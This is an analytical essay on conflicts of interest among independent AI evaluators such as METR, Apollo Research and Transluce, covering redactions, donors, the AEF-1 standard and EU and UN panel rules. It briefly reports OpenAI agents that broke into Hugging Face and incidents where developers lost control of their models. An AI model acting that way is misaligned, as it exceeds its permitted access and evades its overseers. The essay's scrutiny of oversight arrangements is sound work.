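METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone can check them. METR published its main results on 5 November.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Most of this work came before the October announcement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to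 Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units of text by which developers sell the use of their models, and METR used most of them to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of test scores. On that index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less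 than its competitors do. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

With a range this wide, a secondary interest could shift the headline figure without anyone writing anything false, but it is much less clear which way METR's interests would shift it. A low figure would have supported Anthropic's public position that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A high one would have supported Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down, fit METR's stated concern that humanity could lose control of AI, and perhaps pleased Anthropic's investors. Someone who knew all of METR's ties could not have predicted its verdict from them, though such predictions were possible for many speakers at FDA meetings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so the team apparently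 did not all agree.

### Who could change the text

The terms of METR's work varied a good deal over 2026. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release, with ten business days of access under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR then approved the final wording. The table compares these terms with those of three other assessments. The first, the *Frontier Risk Report*, also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI.

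| Published | METR's work | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | *Frontier Risk Report* | Redact its own non-public information, or leave the pilot unannounced | Some supporting detail removed |
| September | Test of Claude Opus 5.5 | Review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October | Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes |
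| 5 November | Assessment of research speed | Redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing from it. Jurkovic and colleagues, who call that review relatively lightweight, based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had little confidential information to disclose. The November team saw far more confidential material. The number of redactions depends partly on how much confidential material an evaluator sees, so it is a poor measure of how hard a company pressured its evaluator.

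METR had secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR opens the assessment by stating that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

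That reason is plausible. A rival could learn a lot from the details of how a leading developer speeds up its research, and if fast progress is dangerous, keeping those details private may even be good for safety. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and only people who have seen the missing passages can tell the difference. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it. So even readers who fully trust METR's honesty can't check its judgement. Cotra had warned in September that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Six weeks later METR, Cotra's employer, published an assessment whose readers have to rely largely on such judgement.

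The arrangement is still better than redacting evidence without telling readers. Readers who know that most of the best evidence is missing can be less confident in the conclusion, or press Anthropic to release more. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it noted that the report drew substantially on non-public evidence but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

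### The conflict policy and the job talks

METR's stated policy for assessments of companies is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in each report any that remain. Mitigating them first makes sense because METR can still change the team before the work starts.

Some METR staff have cut their own ties to AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and later sold all the equity from that job to minimise real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. On leaving OpenAI, Barnes had also signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause. Barnes could not cancel the agreement alone, but now understands from legal advice that the clause is probably unenforceable. Neither tie gave Barnes a reason to favour Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but both would matter if METR compared the two companies.

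The job talks that Bak-Coleman reported between one of the evaluators and Anthropic are more serious. A useful standard, similar to the FDA's rule on appearance issues, is what a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would think. Such a person could worry about an open job offer from the company under review without suspecting the evaluator of dishonesty. Friendship with an Anthropic engineer would usually raise a milder doubt, depending on how close the friendship was and whether the engineer's work was under review.

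Recusal would be difficult here because a team equivalent to two and a half people can hardly spare one. The least disruptive remedy is to postpone the hiring talks until METR has published. That delays the evaluator by a few months at most, and Anthropic can wait too. Embedded work increases the need for such a rule, because evaluators who spend weeks in a developer's offices meet the people who hire and show them how good they are.

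### What METR gave up for access

In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR admits that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected the project's design and some of its judgement calls. This admission is better evidence about access dependence than earlier arguments, which mostly reasoned from incentives.

One concession allowed any of the companies to withdraw, for any reason, at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. This can distort what the public learns even if everything published is true. Suppose ten companies join such a pilot and the evaluators find something alarming at three of them. If two of those three withdraw, the report will show a problem at one company in eight, when the true rate is three in ten. The actual report covered four companies, and its readers cannot tell whether any others withdrew.

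METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It flagged them in the text only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective, and several interesting details were removed without any note. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes dropped criticisms of a company when it could not firmly defend them and they had little bearing on its main findings.

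METR lists dropping weak or irrelevant criticisms among the effects of its relationships with companies, and does not mention dropping flattering claims for the same reasons. The practice may have been ordinary good editing, since careful writers also drop such claims. But if evaluators hold criticism to a higher standard of proof than praise, the report will favor the company even if each sentence is defensible. This kind of bias is hard for readers to detect because the evidence for it is in what the evaluators left out.

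The report's terms were an improvement in one respect, because the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR's admissions show that its dependence on the companies for access changed the process, but they don't show how much it changed the conclusions. METR stands by the conclusions and believes that this dependence did not change them in any way that matters.

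### The critics' case

In a post published soon after Amodei's essay, Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The most serious objection is that METR's staff have social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom work in the same research centre. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated a client's managers would normally have to withdraw from the audit, and that an accountant whose boss had done so might have to as well. By that standard, METR might have to recuse itself altogether. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

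Gyges also thinks that METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. The November assessment, with its 15 interviews, partly supports this, since a team of that size can study one question but can't monitor a company. The comparison with bank supervisors is even weaker, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while METR's staff know that Anthropic can dismiss them.

More money and staff would fix the problem of size, and a law or a binding contract could fix revocable access, but none of these would address friendships between evaluators and developers. Rotating staff between developers might help a little, as might recruiting from outside the small community where evaluators and developers tend to meet, though these recruits would know less about the models, at least at first.

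The accountancy standard is also harder to apply here, because an accounting firm that recuses itself has competitors who can take the job. If METR had stood aside in August, Anthropic might have found a less qualified evaluator or none. This is an argument for openly granting a waiver and giving the reasons, rather than ignoring the ties, but nobody has authority over both organisations to grant one.

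### Testing the claims about money

Critics who allege a financial conflict of interest point to donors. In a social media post attacking what he calls the Anthropic Network, Bass (2026) argued that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" because it depends on the growth of more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, put this stock into the Good Ventures Foundation, which according to Bass finances most of the organisations around METR.

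METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and that it also refuses donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. The second rule matters because it excludes a group of people who are both rich and interested in AI safety. On its website, METR thanks the Audacious Project, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute, and several funds that pool or direct other people's donations. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the funder through which Dustin Moskovitz's money mostly reaches AI safety, but it also thanks "many others" without naming them.

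Gyges makes the argument more carefully. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges writes that METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but its latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient financed. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would receive it, but admits to having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million that METR announced in August, it is about 14% of the total.

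METR's list of donors does not rule out indirect funding linked to Anthropic. The list includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt took part in that round. It does not give any donor's current holdings. An Anthropic employee could also give to a pooled fund without naming METR as the recipient. This would not obviously break METR's rule, but some of the money might still reach METR.

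Some of METR's money probably does come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Bass argues that METR cannot afford to hurt Anthropic's share price, but METR would bear almost none of the loss. If a harsh report cut the company's value by 1%, stock worth $7.7 billion would lose $77 million, more than METR raised in six months. But if the foundation reduced all its grants by 1%, a $10 million grant would shrink by only $100,000. A donor who takes offence and stops giving is a much greater threat to an evaluator than a slightly smaller pool of money. Neither Bass nor Gyges offers evidence that a donor has threatened to do this.

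The dependence is stronger for the field as a whole. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's next wave of money depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. Stan's example of an exposed evaluator is Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents and runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. If one of those companies collapsed, many people in AI safety could lose their jobs, regardless of what METR had written. That gives the whole profession a mild interest in the industry's success, which METR cannot remove by refusing company money.

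The free tokens are a more direct benefit. Gyges estimates that METR could make many millions of dollars by selling them, but accepts that it never would. The tokens save METR money, and a developer can stop supplying them. METR also gets tokens from Anthropic's competitors. With $71 million in new commitments, METR might consider paying for some of the tokens it uses.

### Findings that Anthropic may not have wanted

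METR has embarrassed Anthropic several times, which suggests that its ties to the company do not control its verdicts. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February report in some detail, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey of its staff's AI use provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own earlier research had found that people answering similar surveys are poor judges of the effects of using AI. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

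METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, alongside the main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold meant to provide an early warning.

The most awkward finding concerned Anthropic's wording. In August the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa writes that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that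 "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Only someone with access to the private version could have noticed the difference between the two versions. Anthropic could presumably have redacted the passage as non-public information, but did not.

These criticisms are good evidence that METR is not simply a public relations exercise, but weaker evidence that its judgement is unaffected by conflicts of interest. They concern how well Anthropic argued and what it told the public. None of the reviews concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, which would have harmed the company far more. That may be because the models were not that dangerous. But a reviewer can also criticise details harshly while reaching a lenient verdict, and the harsh criticism then makes the verdict more persuasive.

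The headline result was also not clearly unwelcome to Anthropic. Amodei, its chief executive, had already named the speed-up as a leading concern in September and used it to argue for slower development, so METR's estimate supported his case. Anthropic also gained when Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group", a description that a company might value highly.

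A more informative test would compare METR's drafts before and after a developer has commented on them. Jurkovic and colleagues provide part of this comparison by reporting that Anthropic's feedback led only to small changes in wording and method. Publishing a list of the changes would let readers judge for themselves, and would have few drawbacks where the text contains no secrets.

### Accenture, the paid alternative

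In September 2026 Anthropic also hired Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, with Anthropic paying for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for such work yet existed.

Anthropic is right about the funding. It chose and pays Accenture, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the reform, and it can choose a different firm next time. Like METR, Accenture needs Anthropic's consent to see anything, but it also has a financial tie to the company. But a large consulting firm has many clients, so losing one would hurt it less. It also has less of a reputation in AI risk to defend, and its staff are less likely to have friends at Anthropic or a published view on whether AI will escape human control.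 It may, however, have other commercial interests in the AI industry.

The two evaluators have different enough weaknesses that each would be a useful check on the other. Anthropic could give both the same question and records, and have each write its verdict before seeing the other's. If they agreed, readers would have more reason to trust the result than from either verdict alone, especially where Anthropic had redacted the evidence. If they disagreed, readers could compare the two reports to see which judgements the verdict depended on.

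## Conflict rules written by AI evaluators

Several evaluators, including METR, have written rules about their own conflicts of interest. The most detailed shared set is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025 as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Organisations that it covers helped write it. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* lists AEF-1 among the standards its staff contributed to. SecureBio also describes itself as a co-developer. These organisations know the practical problems of evaluation well, but they also have an interest in a standard they can meet.

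### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and covers much more than conflicts of interest. According to SecureBio, it also covers the access evaluators need, their control over the analysis, how much they publish about their methods, and how they protect sensitive information.

The AEF-1 clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes bar the developer from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator and require the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The evaluator must also disclose if one of the developer's competitors owns part of it. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, AEF-1 also requires each evaluator to publish and follow its own conflict policy.

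AEF-1 ends with a checklist of specific questions. One is whether anyone on the evaluation team "simultaneously" has a job with the developer or a direct competitor. Checklists make reports easy to compare, but an evaluator can truthfully answer "no" while having a tie the question doesn't cover.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, sets stricter conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the organisations they embed, or have other significant commercial business with them. Evaluators should not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings. The limit on other business could matter for a firm like Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate it, if the two also do other large business together. The letter has no legal force, but it calls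 for conditions like these to be "standardized, codified, and enforced".

### Four sets of rules

Individual evaluators have added their own rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) summarises an internal policy, and Transluce and SecureBio describe how they apply AEF-1. The Forum's column in the table combines AEF-1 with the conditions for embedded evaluators.

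| Issue | AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo Research | Transluce | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for the evaluation | Allowed | Yes, at the market rate | Allowed, but none so far | Costs only, or nothing |
| Pay depends on the findings | Barred for embedded evaluators | Refused | No specific rule | Refused |
| Other money from developers | No control by the developer | No side grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | Accepted, if the funder gets no editorial control | No control by any developer |
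| Staff with a financial interest | Disclosure | Recusal | Recusal if the interest is significant | Disclosure, plus a separate policy |
| What readers learn | Potential conflicts in each evaluation | No commitment in the published norms | Yearly share of revenue, and funding ties with each result | Funding and other conflicts in each report |

The rules agree most closely on pay that depends on the findings, a practice hardly anyone would defend. They differ most on where an evaluator's money should come from.

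### Charging developers the market rate

Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. This reduces its need for donors, some of whom may own shares in a developer. It also avoids underpayment, which led some auditors in Gujarat to skip readings. Apollo describes the arrangement as suitable until the field is mature enough for other ways of paying to look promising.

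An evaluator paid by developers needs repeat business, and Apollo cannot stop a client from going elsewhere after a harsh report. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 a year, and a harsh report would cut the chance of another contract from 90% to 60%. The evaluator has kept Apollo's rule, because the fee for the current report is the same whatever it concludes, but the harsh report still costs it $150,000 in expected income.

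An evaluator with many clients could afford to lose one. Readers can't tell how much this protects Apollo, because its published norms don't commit it to reporting how much of its income comes from each developer.

Apollo also refuses grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This is a good rule because a developer could otherwise reward a lenient report with a donation the following year, when people might not connect the two.

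SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. An evaluator that makes no profit on a contract has less to lose when the contract ends. But the difference may be small if the costs include salaries, because the evaluator may then have to dismiss staff.

### Donations from developers' employees

Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, although its policy allows them. It accepts donations from people who work for developers and publishes their share of its revenue. In 2025, unrestricted personal donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of Transluce's revenue, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. None of the money came from the companies themselves.

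This reduces the conflict that Apollo has. A manager who dislikes a report can cancel a contract, but has much less control over how colleagues spend their own money. People who donate to an organisation that checks their employer may also want it to be strict.

But the donors probably have some of their wealth in their employer's shares, and they may have friends among the people whose work Transluce criticises. The two groups of donors don't balance each other, because Anthropic's employees gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's. If every Anthropic donor stopped giving, Transluce would lose almost a third (32%) of its revenue. One person giving that 32% would have far more influence than any of a hundred people giving 0.32% each, but the policy commits Transluce to publishing the share and not the number of donors.

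METR refuses such donations, so the field's leading evaluators disagree about whether they are acceptable. If AEF-1 had banned these donations, the organisation that chairs the Forum would have lost 38% of its 2025 revenue. This is a reason to let people outside the Forum help with the next version, though it does not show that money shaped the standard.

Transluce's evaluation of how AI models respond to users in a mental health crisis is a useful example of disclosure under AEF-1. It covered 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Transluce published the results with a detailed AEF-1 disclosure and a template of the legal agreements it had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Readers can see from a contract what a developer could and could not do, which they can't learn from a "yes" or "no" on a checklist. Epoch, by contrast, published OpenAI's rights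 over FrontierMath only after contributors complained.

Transluce also released more than 50,000 test conversations and over a million automated judgements of them, so anyone who suspects that it went easy on Anthropic can regrade the conversations. Transluce's donations would be more worrying in an assessment like the one METR did of Anthropic, where readers could not see most of the key evidence.

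### Who may hold shares

All these policies treat staff shareholdings as a concern, but they differ on who must be recused. Apollo recuses anyone considered to have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated. Transluce recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a "significant financial interest" in it, including one held through a spouse or dependant.

Neither policy gives a figure, whereas the American heart associations do, so someone has to decide case by case. Transluce's policy defines direct equity as a holding tied to one company's value and not held through a diversified fund. Google shares held through an employee's diversified pension fund therefore don't count.

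In their proposal for auditing frontier AI companies, Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity. Other team members would disclose theirs. This is more lenient than Apollo's rule, and it would let an audit team include a former employee who knows a developer's systems but still owns shares in it.

The case for the distinction is that the lead auditor usually has the most influence over the verdict. The distinction works less well in a very small team, where a shareholder may be the only person who understands a crucial piece of evidence. The lead auditor would then have to rely on the shareholder's interpretation, even if the shares had been disclosed. A compromise would be to let shareholders explain how a system works but have someone else judge whether it is safe.

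### Bak-Coleman's critique

In late November 2026, Bak-Coleman mapped the links between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities, and questioned whether the members were independent. People involved with the Forum replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman responded with a second post on 3 December, arguing that the standard was full of loopholes.

The post opens with an invented case. Andy and his sister start an AI company, and their father invests in it. Andy gives his shares to his sister and leaves to set up an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up. He worries that he would lose the job and future evaluations if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favourable one and accepts the offer. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in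 the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

That may be true of the specific questions, but AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and Andy would breach that duty if he kept quiet about any of this. The case does show a weakness in how AEF-1 prompts people, because those who don't think of a tie as a conflict are unlikely to report it under a general heading. The FDA's disclosure form has a similar weakness on roles in advocacy groups.

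#### Past jobs and job offers

The employment question covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation, as the word "simultaneously" makes clear. An evaluator who left the company a month earlier, has just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it can answer "no". Bak-Coleman is right about this gap and gives real examples. For instance, the AEF-1 checklist in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* did not mention that one contributor had recently worked at OpenAI.

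METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how the general duty can help. METR answered "no" to the employment question but disclosed elsewhere that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Readers learned of the tie, but only after the evaluator had done the work.

A second question about the recent past would fix much of this with little extra work. People in AI change jobs so often that a window as long as the one *PNAS* uses would cover many evaluators. The window can be that long for disclosure, which doesn't exclude anyone, but a recusal rule would need a shorter one. Job offers need a separate question because they concern the future and the company can still withdraw them.

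#### Competitors as owners

AEF-1 forbids a developer from controlling the evaluator that assesses it but, as Bak-Coleman points out, does not expressly forbid the developer's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and vice versa.

The closest real case is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in before OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not bar Goodfire from the work. The public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so this case does not show that an evaluator has been captured.

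It is also hard to predict which way the tie would bias Goodfire. Anthropic might benefit if Goodfire criticised OpenAI. But as an investor, Anthropic also benefits when Goodfire does well, and keeping OpenAI as a partner helps Goodfire. Ties to competitors did not sway FDA committee members in the expected direction either. Confidentiality may be a bigger worry, because an embedded assessor learns things about OpenAI that a competitor would want to know.

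The Forum's later conditions partly close this gap. They bar "frontier AI companies" in general, which would include competitors, from owning or governing an embedded evaluator, but they don't clearly cover a minority stake like the one Anthropic bought. Apollo's rule against accepting investments might not cover such a stake either. It applies only to investments from organisations Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate, so an evaluator with the same rule could accept Anthropic's investment and assess only OpenAI.

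#### Family and friends

AEF-1 covers direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. In the invented case, a sister owns the shares and a father holds the investment, so AEF-1 covers neither. The FDA's rule on appearance issues, which depends on what a reasonable person would think, could cover a sister or a close friend.

Bak-Coleman quotes such a test from METR's own policy, which is whether an unaffiliated reasonable person would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details. The Forum could add this test to its checklist to cover the sister, the father and the job offer without listing more relatives.

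A rule about equity also misses unpaid positions. For example, Paul Christiano, the spouse of an outside investigator, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation. Transluce's policy counts the foundation as an AI developer, but its automatic recusal rule covers what a spouse owns, and a board seat may come with no shares. Transluce would have to decide such a case under its broader duty to mitigate conflicts.

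#### Future access

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model. This is correct, and evaluators could not fix it by drafting better rules, because developers decide who gets access. The Forum's letter is more useful here because it addresses the companies. In it, the Forum asks them to protect embedded evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, and calls for funding that would continue even if a developer were displeased. Even so, a company could still choose a different evaluator next time and give an inoffensive reason for the change.

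Another option is to rotate evaluators, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests as a way to reduce familiarity and the risk that a developer captures an evaluator over repeated assessments. An evaluator has less to gain from pleasing the developer if its turn will end on a fixed date regardless of what it writes. Rotation would be less effective among a dozen organisations than among a hundred, because each would expect to return sooner.

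The same paper warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine its independence. Evaluators cannot prevent this through a policy on their own staff, so they need to negotiate who controls these materials, and who may redact the report, before they start. SecureBio has already decided that developers may identify confidential business information in its reports but may not remove results to hide unfavourable findings.

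#### Donors' holdings

AEF-1 also allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, according to Bak-Coleman. In the earlier post on indirect funding, Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some of these donors have given their shares to charity and some former employees have sold theirs. Bak-Coleman answers that the structure matters more than individual intentions, and that the public has to find the evaluators credible.

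Selling shares removes a person's own financial gain from a lenient verdict, though perceptions matter too. Moving shares to a charity does less to remove the financial interest of organisations that depend on that charity's grants.

Transluce's disclosure only partly answers the objection. Its policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they donated. It would not count someone who left Anthropic with a large shareholding and donated a month later, or an outside investor in the company. The other 62% of Transluce's 2025 revenue could therefore include money from people with large stakes in developers.

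Evaluators often won't know what their donors own, but they could ask every donor who provides more than, say, 5% of their revenue whether that donor has direct equity in a developer, and publish the answers. This would involve only a handful of donors, the ones whose funding an evaluator depends on most.

### Little about advocacy ties

The evaluators' rules focus on money from developers. AEF-1's employment question covers the developer and its direct competitors. Apollo recuses people with a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated, and Transluce's definitions cover developers, their employees and closely related bodies such as the OpenAI Foundation. Neither Apollo's policy nor Transluce's mentions groups that campaign on AI.

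An evaluator could be a paid adviser to a group that campaigns to halt AI development, or to a trade association that lobbies against AI regulation, and still answer "no" to the employment question. Apollo's and Transluce's recusal rules would not require the evaluator to stand aside in either case. The general duty in AEF-1 might require the evaluator to disclose the post, but only if they or their employer recognised it as a potential conflict.

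*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. It calls for research into when these conflicts sway evaluators. The argument holds for beliefs, but much less for a salary or board seat at a campaign group, which an evaluator can report as easily as a salary or consulting contract from a developer.

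The gap also affects how readers interpret funding. Bak-Coleman traces much of the Forum members' support to effective altruism and treats the links as a threat to their independence from industry. But this money is meant to reduce the risks of AI, and a donor with that aim might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. If the donor also owns part of a developer, the two interests conflict. A list that shows only the shares, or only the cause, would mislead readers about which result the donor might prefer.

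The AI Evaluator Forum's letter contains something close to a balance rule for opinions that come with no post or payment. It asks companies to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. But the company still chooses which viewpoints to invite, so a developer that wanted a mild result could pick two sceptics of AI risk who disagree about minor points. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that regulators make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator, which would remove that option.

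The Forum would need only a small change to cover paid jobs. It could extend its employment question to any organisation that campaigns or lobbies on AI policy, whichever side it takes, and ask about the past few years as well as the present.

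## Conflict rules in public panels and audit laws for AI

Public bodies have begun to set conflict rules for AI experts too. The European Union bars people who work for AI developers from its scientific panel, while the United Nations lets them join its panel if they disclose their interests. In the United States, Illinois and California have passed laws on who may audit or verify AI systems. Officials and legislators wrote these rules, so evaluators have less opportunity than they had with AEF-1 to choose a standard they already meet.

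### Who can join the EU's panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts to help the European Commission enforce it. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office on matters such as evaluating general-purpose models, and it can alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. Article 68 requires members to be independent of any "provider" of AI. The term covers a university or charity that releases an AI system under its own name, as well as companies such as OpenAI. Members must also publicly declare their interests.

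The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) defines independence more precisely. During their two-year term, experts may not work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Without that condition, the ban would cover anyone who pays for a chatbot, but people could still dispute whether it covers, say, a small consulting fee. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) omits the condition and starts the ban on the day a candidate applies.

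The ban does not extend to past jobs or to shares. Someone who left a developer last month, or who owns a large stake in one, can join unless officials decide that the interest is a conflict. To help them decide, candidates must declare:

- jobs, consulting and unpaid posts in the past five years with any company or non-profit that has an interest in the field;
- grants and other research support in the same period, to them or to their research institution;
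- current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company, or with at least 5% of its voting rights;
- any position in the past five years, paid or unpaid, in which they represented interests or defended an opinion in the field;
- interests of a spouse, child or parent that people could see as undermining the candidate's independence.

A candidate must declare posts in campaign groups or trade associations as well as jobs at developers, and grants from foundations as well as from companies. These requirements cover much more than the evaluators' own rules do.

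Indirect funding can still go undeclared. Researchers must name the foundation that paid for their work, but not say whether the foundation owns part of a developer. The threshold for shares applies to each company separately, so a candidate with €9,000 in each of four developers need not list any of the €36,000. Brothers and sisters do not count as close family. A general question at the end of the form, about anything else that could undermine independence, might reveal such interests, but only if the candidate recognises them as a problem. AEF-1's general duty has the same weakness.

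The FDA relies only on what candidates report, but Commission staff also check public information, such as publications, for potential conflicts. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the candidate, keep them out of particular meetings or drafting work, or make them abstain from discussion and voting. The American heart associations, by contrast, let conflicted panellists join every discussion.

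Being able to exclude someone from a single task is valuable because small groups do much of the panel's work. An alert about a model needs a majority of the panel, or 31 of the 60 members, so one biased member can do little to cause or prevent one. But the Commission can give other tasks to a rapporteur, who leads the work, and just two contributors, and in a group that small one biased member could shape the report. The regulation therefore requires the Commission to consider possible conflicts when it picks the rapporteur and contributors.

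### The EU's 60 experts

The European Commission filled all 60 seats despite the ban and a limit of three nationals from any one country. Most of the experts are academics, and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Excluding developers' current staff is evidently practical for a panel whose members give advice alongside their main jobs. It may be harder for an evaluation inside a developer, which can take months and depends on knowing how the company's systems work.

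Some members come from the evaluators whose independence critics have questioned. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Hjalmar Wijk co-wrote METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes rigorous AI audits. AVERI refuses cash from the leading developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

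These ties do not seem to break the rules. The ban concerns an expert's own job and contracts, and does not mention benefits that a developer gives the expert's employer. Widening the ban to cover all such benefits would be a mistake, because it would exclude most people with recent experience of testing advanced models. It makes more sense to keep experts with these ties off specific tasks. On 9 October 2026, for instance, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models. An expert who had investigated such an incident could tell the others a great deal, but should not lead a review of whether the investigation was sound.

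The regulation already has a rule for one case of this kind. The Commission can hire a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it must first consider whether the appointment would compromise any task the member is doing for the panel. If so, it must give that task to someone else.

### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years and summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, but they have no regulatory powers. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so after appointment. It does not specify who should act on the disclosures.

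| Issue | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
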